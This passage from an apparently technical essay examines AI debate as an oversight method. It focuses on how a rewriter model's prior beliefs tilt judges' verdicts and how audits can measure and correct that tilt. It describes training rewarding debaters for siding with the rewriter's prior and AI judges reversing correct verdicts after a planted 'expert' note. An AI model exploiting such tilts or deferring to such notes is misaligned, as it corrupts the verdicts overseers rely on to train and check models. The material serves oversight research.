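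The tilt's effect depends on the form of the reward. If the winner gets 1 and the loser 0, the tilt matters only in debates where it flips the verdict, but in those it decides the entire reward. If the reward is a probability, the tilt changes it a little in every debate, even when the verdict stays the same. Such shifts were common in several of the tests by Lukassen and colleagues, where a typical decision model kept its verdict but moved its probability by more than 0.10 on 19 to 24 percent of prompts.

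When a debating model proposes its own answer, as in the experiments by Elasky and colleagues and by Kenton and colleagues, it can get more reward by choosing the side the rewriter favors. The model doesn't need to know that a rewriter exists or try to exploit one, because training reinforces the answers that won. Researchers can prevent this by assigning the sides and having each debater argue for both equally often.

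Elasky and colleagues point out that accepting a wrong answer is worse for training than rejecting a correct one, because it teaches a model that flawed reasoning is good enough, while rejecting a correct answer only withholds a reward. In the pairings where criticism helped, it mainly reduced the acceptance of wrong answers, by 7 to 10 percentage points. A rewriter that agrees with a wrong answer and softens the criticism of it would undo part of that reduction.

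Extra rounds may help more during training than in single verdicts. Kenton and colleagues found that a deliberately weakened judge became less reliable as training went on, but more slowly when the model could reply to the critic. Preliminary tests with a stronger judge showed no such benefit. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the speed of the decline may matter more than the judge's starting accuracy. A constant tilt could be hard to detect by measuring that speed, because it is present from the start of training and need not get worse. If developers build their next rewriter from the trained model, that rewriter will start with a stronger version of the same prior.

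## How can the tilt be detected and corrected?

A judge may be right to change its verdict after a debate is rewritten, because the rewriter is meant to remove rhetoric, and a debater who won through rhetoric alone should then lose. An audit therefore has to cancel out the effect of removing rhetoric before it can measure the tilt. Several designs can do this, but there appear to be no tests of them on rewritten debates. The evidence on how to correct the tilt is also indirect and comes mostly from question answering, grading and ordinary editing.

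### Why isn't it enough to count changed verdicts?

Suppose rewriting changes 120 verdicts out of 1,000, 80 toward the side the rewriter agrees with and 40 away from it. Even a rewriter with no tilt could produce this imbalance. A debater with a weak case has more reason to rely on rhetoric. If the rewriter's opinions are usually correct, most of the weak cases will be on the other side, and removing their rhetoric will help the side the rewriter agrees with. Debates can contain plenty of rhetoric. In their study of human and AI judges, Carro and colleagues told the debaters to use "both logical reasoning and persuasive rhetoric" and never to concede.

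The judge may also react to the new wording itself. When Huang and colleagues reworded policy statements, larger models moved to a neutral or uncertain answer more often than smaller ones. A judge like that might give smaller margins in any reworded debate, regardless of the rewriter's opinions.

Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026), in *Poli-Bias*, measured this kind of background inconsistency before looking for bias. They gave seven open-weight models descriptions of imaginary violations of international law, then swapped the aggressor and the target. Another model scored, from 0 to 15, how differently each pair of answers treated the two countries. Just rewording the opening sentence of the prompt produced considerable differences. Swapping the countries added 1.24 points for countries in conflict or political tension, but also 0.57 for fictional countries and countries without recent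 conflicts.

On a scale from 0 to 3 for depth of argument, answers about countries in conflict or tension differed by 1.18 points on average, but rewording alone produced a difference of 0.94, so the raw scores could be misleading. An audit of a rewriter needs similar controls, such as arguments about invented places, on which the rewriter can have no opinion.

### Which tests can isolate the tilt?

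The most direct test uses mirrored pairs of arguments. The auditor writes one argument, then swaps the names and the conclusion to make its opposite. The paraphrasing model rewrites both. A judge reads each original and each rewrite separately and estimates how likely its conclusion is to be true. Both originals contain the same rhetoric, so removing it should lower both estimates by about the same amount. If the estimate consistently falls less for one side, the difference between the two drops measures the tilt.

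Abboud and colleagues built their pairs this way, from 61 templates with blanks for the two countries. Having a model write both arguments is riskier. Carro and colleagues found that models debate more persuasively for what they believe, so the two arguments could be unequal from the start.

Even a well-matched pair can give a misleading result, because the same sneer may work better against a position the judge already doubts. Removing it would then weaken one argument more than the other, even if the rewriter were perfect. To account for this, people can remove the rhetoric from both originals by hand, and the auditor can compare the model's rewrites with theirs. Abdulhai and colleagues used a similar baseline when they compared the models' essays with the students' own revisions of the same drafts. An easier check is to use pairs that contain no rhetoric, since a perfect rewriter would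 leave their strength unchanged. However, this doesn't test what the rewriter does when it has to remove a sneer.

The auditor can use debates with known answers to test whether the tilt causes mistakes. This takes two groups of questions, one where the rewriter's prior is right and one where a surprising answer is true. If the debaters use similar amounts of rhetoric in both groups, removing the rhetoric should affect accuracy about equally in both, whereas a tilt would raise accuracy in the first group and lower it in the second. Detecting the 8.5-percentage-point gap that a tilt of 0.2 caused in the earlier example would take roughly 400 debates in each group, even if the groups were equally hard to begin with.

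In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) show how to count flipped verdicts. They had AI judges decide whether another model had completed a task, with and without a note claiming that an expert had reached the opposite verdict. They ran each judgment three times under each condition and used the majority verdict, so that one erratic run would not count as a flip. They also counted correct verdicts that became wrong separately from wrong verdicts that became correct. An audit of a rewriter should do the same, since overall accuracy could stay level even if both kinds of flip were common.

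Suitable debates could come from work such as *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), in which models argue over whether factual claims are true and can cite reference sources. It is hard to find true claims that the rewriter still rates as unlikely, and puzzles like the Monty Hall problem are too famous to use. Results from settled questions also may not apply to contested ones.

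Ordinary debates can serve as test material if the auditor measures the rewriter's opinion on each question and fits a regression:

*change in margin = a + b × rewriter's opinion + c × difference in rhetoric + error*

The opinion is positive when the rewriter agrees with the first side, and the difference in rhetoric is how much more rhetoric the first side used than the second. The coefficient *b* estimates how much the margin shifts for each unit of opinion. This method needs no artificial arguments, but it depends on measuring opinion and rhetoric well. Better evidence can also look like tilt if the rewriter tends to agree with the side that has it. The number of topics matters more than the number of debates. Detecting a correlation of 0.41, which Tsirtsis and colleagues found between opinion and editing bias, would take about 45 independent topics.

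An auditor can use opposite personas to separate the rewriter's opinion from the quality of the arguments. The same model rewrites the same debate twice, once told that it supports the first side and once told that it opposes that side. The original arguments and the judge stay the same. Suppose the margin is +0.5 with the supporting persona, −0.3 with the opposing one and +0.3 with neither. The midpoint of the two persona margins is +0.1, so the ordinary rewriter's margin is 0.2 above it. That difference equals the tilt only if the personas shift the margin by equal amounts in opposite directions from a neutral rewriter's result, which is difficult to establish.

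A persona may also lead the model to slant its paraphrases deliberately, so the test is more useful for checking the audit itself. Tsirtsis and colleagues used it this way to confirm that their scores measured real bias. If even strong personas barely move the judge's margin, the audit probably could not detect an ordinary tilt either.

Repeated paraphrasing can magnify a tilt too small to see after one rewrite. Perez and colleagues ran texts through chains of 50 rewrites and fitted a line that predicted a property of the final text, such as positivity, from the value of that property in the starting text. A slope near 1 means the starting value still matters at the end, while a slope near 0 means all texts end up in about the same place.

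The same method could estimate a rewriter's neutral point. If each rewrite keeps a share *m* of a text's distance from the neutral point *v*, then after *n* rewrites:

*final score = mⁿ × original score + (1 − mⁿ) × v*

Suppose *m* is 0.95 and *v* is 0.6. If two opposing arguments start equally far from the midpoint, their losses differ by only 0.01 after one rewrite and by 0.045 after five.

Real chains may not follow this formula. Most of the change in Belem and colleagues' scientific findings came in the first rewrite, so more rounds would magnify little in a case like that. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that repeatedly processed text can diverge or fall into cycles. Because Wang and colleagues found two-step cycles, an auditor should check both odd and even rounds. Adding other models or languages to the chain would confuse the result, since Mohamed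 and colleagues found that this often increases distortion.

### A worked audit

In this invented example, an auditor wants to know whether a rewriter favors working from home. In a separate conversation, the rewriter's answer is that people probably get more done at home. The auditor records this opinion before looking at any results, then writes a mirrored pair.

| Side | Original | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|
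| Home | "Any competent manager can see this. Harlow Insurance let its staff work from home, and they handled 6 percent more claims a day. Companies should let people work from home." | "After Harlow Insurance let its staff work from home, they handled 6 percent more claims a day. Fewer interruptions make it easier to concentrate. Companies should let people work from home." |
| Office | "Any competent manager can see this. Marlow Insurance brought its staff back to the office, and they handled 6 percent more claims a day. Companies should bring people back to the office." | "After Marlow Insurance brought its staff back to the office, they handled 6 percent more claims a day. Companies should bring people back to the office." |

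The judge reads one text at a time, with no memory of the others, and estimates the probability that the text's conclusion is right. The auditor converts each probability to log-odds.

| Side | Original | Rewrite | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home | 68% (0.75) | 65% (0.62) | −0.13 |
| Office | 63% (0.53) | 55% (0.20) | −0.33 |

Both arguments became weaker, as they should when a rewriter removes an insult to anyone who disagrees. The tilt is the difference between the two changes:

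*tilt = −0.13 − (−0.33) = 0.20*

The judge rated the original case for working from home slightly stronger, perhaps because of its own opinion. That difference doesn't count toward the tilt, because the calculation compares each rewrite with its original.

The four judgments can't show how the tilt arose. The texts here suggest that removing the opening sentence lowered each argument's score by about 0.33, and that the added explanation raised the score of the case for working from home by 0.20. But the scores would be the same if removing the opening had lowered each by 0.13 and the rewriter had also weakened the case for the office by 0.20. The effect on the margin in a debate would also be the same.

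One pair proves very little, since the difference will vary from pair to pair. If *SD* is the standard deviation of these differences, the number of pairs needed is:

*pairs = (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² / tilt²*

The 1.96 limits the risk of reporting a nonexistent tilt to 5 percent. The 0.84 sets the audit's power, its chance of detecting a tilt of the stated size, at 80 percent. With a tilt of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 1.0, the audit needs 7.84 / 0.04 = 196 pairs. Each pair takes four judgments, so the judge has to read 784 texts.

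| Tilt to detect | *SD* = 0.5 | *SD* = 1.0 | *SD* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 196 | 784 | 1,764 |
| 0.2 | 49 | 196 | 441 |
| 0.4 | 13 | 49 | 111 |

Suppose the auditor runs 196 pairs and the average difference is 0.23. The standard error is 1.0 / √196, or about 0.07, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.09 to 0.37. The audit has found a tilt, but the interval is too wide to show whether the tilt is minor or large enough to flip a tenth of debates.

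Part of the standard deviation comes from random differences between rewrites of the same text, and the auditor can reduce this part by averaging several rewrites of each text. If the pairs themselves have a standard deviation of 0.8 and the rewriting adds 0.6, the total is √(0.64 + 0.36), or 1.0. Averaging four rewrites of every text cuts the rewriting variance from 0.36 to 0.09, which reduces the number of pairs the audit needs from 196 to about 143.

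The formula also assumes that the pairs are independent, but pairs about the same question are usually alike. For a similar reason, Abboud and colleagues calculated their confidence intervals by resampling whole templates. With 20 pairs per question and a correlation of 0.1 among them, the required number of pairs grows by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, to about 570.

If the audit covers several questions, the auditor should count a difference as positive when it favors the side the rewriter agrees with. Otherwise, a tilt toward home working could cancel out a tilt against school uniforms, for example, and make the rewriter look unbiased.

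### Can another model do the audit?

As in the ring-road debate, a model that shares the rewriter's prior can miss the tilt. If the model already assumes that fewer interruptions help people concentrate, the rewriter's extra sentence gives it no new information, so it assigns the same probability to both versions of the case for working from home.

Checking each paraphrase for fidelity catches reversed conclusions, lost figures and made-up sources, but it misses a bias spread across edits that are each defensible. A rewriter constantly chooses between acceptable wordings, such as "found" and "reported," and a checker will rightly pass either one. If the rewriter picks the wording that helps its own side 60 percent of the time instead of 50, an auditor would need to compare about 200 such choices to see the pattern.

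Shared errors also limit the benefit of adding more models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families label how pairs of short texts relate, for example whether one follows from the other. The nine votes carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time. Using only the best model from each family lowered the effective number of votes to 1.9, and so did having all nine reason step by step.

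*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that shared errors became more common as models grew more capable, and *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that different kinds of judge also share errors. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) explains that disagreement within a panel of judges can help expose errors that only some members make, but not errors that all members share. These studies measured mistakes in judging, not whether judges miss the same tilt, so they show only that it would be unwise to assume that a panel's members err independently.

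Human readers bring different background knowledge, and the auditor can choose readers with opposing views on the question. Someone who prefers offices is more likely to notice that the paraphrase added an explanation only to the other argument. Kohli estimated that panels of people are worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, about twice as many as the models. That comparison favors people, because the correct answer was whatever most of 100 annotators had said, and the estimate drew each simulated person's vote independently from those annotators' answers.

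People are also inconsistent. Belem and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 mini's ratings of certainty correlated more strongly with the human consensus (0.47) than the average annotator's did (0.34). To make the model more reliable, they hid which text was the original, asked it to compare the texts in both orders, and recorded no difference when it gave opposite answers. A model can therefore make most of the measurements of a well-defined property such as certainty, with people checking a sample.

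Abboud and colleagues had two people score 50 pairs of answers without seeing the model's scores. On the half of the pairs chosen at random, the two people's agreement with each other was 0.81 and the main AI judge's agreement with them was 0.69, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Hiding the countries' names barely changed that judge's scores, which suggests that its opinions of the countries had little effect. An auditor could hide names in mirrored pairs too, but a sentence about interruptions would still reveal which argument was for working from home.

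For a final check, people should judge the debates rather than rate how neutral the rewrites look, because text can look neutral and still favor one side. The auditor can put the two arguments of a mirrored pair against each other and randomly show each reader either the original debate or the rewritten one. With one verdict per reader, detecting a tilt that moves an even split to 55 percent for one side would take about 1,600 readers for each version. Asking readers for probabilities instead of verdicts and giving each of them several debates would reduce that number.

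### Can a better rewriting procedure prevent the tilt?

A rewriter that sees both arguments at once can compare how it treats them. In the worked example, it might detect that it explained why home working helps but did not explain why the office helps. Seeing both could also make the tilt worse, since the rewriter might use one argument to cast doubt on the other. No test of joint rewriting in debates has turned up.

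*DeFrame* (Lim, Kim and Whang, 2026) provides the closest evidence. Eight small models answered questions about social stereotypes, then considered the same questions in the opposite framing, wrote guidelines for a fair answer and revised their first answers. On one benchmark, this reduced the difference between framings by 92 percent and overall bias by 93 percent on average. However, the correct answer to these questions was always "Unknown," so a procedure that only made the models more cautious would also have scored well. A rewriter has no such safe answer because it has to present two definite positions.

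Using one rewriter for both sides seems to hide style, as intended. In *Beyond the Surface* (2025), DeepSeek-V3 rewrote answers from two models in the same style before one of those models judged them. When DeepSeek-V3 used an "attractive" style, Llama 3.1 8B's preference for its own answers fell from 18.7 to 7.2 percent. The study doesn't show whether the rewriting favored one answer's content.

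A panel of rewriters could cancel the tilt if its members lean in opposite directions. Averaging the margins from two rewriters with tilts of +0.2 and −0.2 removes the tilt, but a panel with tilts of +0.3, +0.2 and +0.1 still has an average tilt of +0.2. The organizer should therefore choose members by their measured tilt on the topic, not by their maker. Giving one model opposite personas would be cheaper, but it might add its own distortions. Neither kind of panel has been tested in debates. Passing the text from one rewriter to the next is a poor substitute, because the paraphrases in Wang and colleagues' experiments still converged when several models took turns.

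Limiting edits would leave the rewriter fewer choices. A general request for minimal edits doesn't reliably work, but narrower rules may do better. In *Voice Under Revision*, telling models to preserve the writer's voice reduced their shift toward abstract language by 76 percent and almost eliminated the loss of clauses that describe events, but it did much less to preserve style overall. In Belem and colleagues' experiments, prompts reduced changes in certainty but did not eliminate them.

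In *Revising Context, Shifting Simulated Stance*, models predicted people's stances in online discussions, and revisions to the evidence or its interpretation appeared to affect the predictions more than changes in surface wording did. This suggests restricting such revisions first. For example, a debate rewriter could be allowed to replace insults and simplify sentences, but not to add reasons, change figures or alter hedges. Its deletions could still favor one side, so this correction needs an audit too.

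### Can the judge or the score correct for the tilt?

Showing the judge the original as well as the rewrite would let it see what the rewriter changed, but would also expose it to the rhetoric that the rewriter removed. One compromise is to have the judge give a verdict on the rewrite before seeing the original, then send the debate to a person if the verdict changes. I found no tests of either arrangement.

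A judge with access to the original may still not use it well. The AI judges in the study by Brown and colleagues could run code and inspect the completed work, but the note about an expert's opinion led them to reverse up to 40 percent of their correct verdicts. Claude judges usually investigated, reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the note. A rewrite is less explicit than such a note, but a judge might still trust a clear, official-looking version over an untidy original.

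Warning the judge also has drawbacks. With a one-line instruction not to defer to earlier verdicts, the note turned 5 percent of correct verdicts wrong instead of 18 percent, but it also corrected only 12 percent of wrong verdicts instead of 30 percent. A warning that the rewriter may be biased could likewise make a judge distrust good paraphrases, and a warning that names the favored side would itself give the judge a hint.

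Subtracting the measured tilt from every margin is simple and doesn't change the texts. The length-controlled win rate is a precedent for this kind of correction. It estimates how often a judge would prefer a model's answers if length had no effect. But subtraction fails when the tilt varies by topic. If the tilt is 0.4 on half the topics and zero on the rest, the average is 0.2, and subtracting that everywhere leaves a tilt of 0.2 on the first half and creates one of −0.2 on the second.

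Measuring each topic separately would fix this, but covering 13 topics, as Tsirtsis and colleagues did, would require about 2,500 mirrored pairs. Subtraction also fails when most debates have no tilt and a few have a large one. If the rewriter drops a decisive fact worth 2.0 log-odds, a correction of 0.2 is far too small. No test of this correction on rewritten debates has turned up.

### Is it better not to rewrite at all?

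Judging the arguments without paraphrasing them eliminates the tilt but keeps the judge's bias toward certain styles. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five AI judges pairs of answers with the same content, one with formatting such as headings and bullet points and the other in plain prose. The bias score was the share of verdicts for the formatted version minus the share for the plain one. It was 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.10 for GPT-4o. On a sample of 30 pairs, two people chose the formatted version 57 percent of the time on average, while four of the five AI judges chose it 73 to 97 percent of the time.

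An ordinary computer program can remove formatting without rewriting any sentences, so it can't bias the debate by adding an explanation or softening a claim. It leaves sneers and empty appeals to common sense in place, but it should run before any rewriter because it removes a large known bias at almost no risk.

Better judging methods can further reduce the need for rewriting. Soumik had judges reason step by step, score five criteria and compare the answers in both orders, counting the result as a tie if the two verdicts differed. This raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with human preferences by 11.5 percentage points and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 7.5, but the gains for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro were smaller and could have been due to chance. The tests used answers to ordinary requests, not debates.

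The case for using a rewriter depends partly on how many verdicts the remaining rhetoric changes. If one side in every debate used a device as effective as the average one in the detective debates, and the margins had a spread of 1.5, the device would flip about 9.6 percent of verdicts. A rewriter that removed the device completely but added a tilt of 0.2 would reduce the flips to the 5.3 percent calculated earlier.

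If the organizers assign sides at random, flips caused by rhetoric favor no opinion in the long run, because rhetoric helps whichever debater uses it. But every flip caused by the tilt favors what the rewriter already believes. Someone who needs the most accurate verdict on a single question might accept the rewriter, while someone looking for systematic errors in a model's beliefs might prefer the original texts, even though they produce more flips. Neither set of verdicts is safe for training without an audit, because verdicts on the original texts reward rhetoric and verdicts on the rewrites reward agreement with the rewriter.
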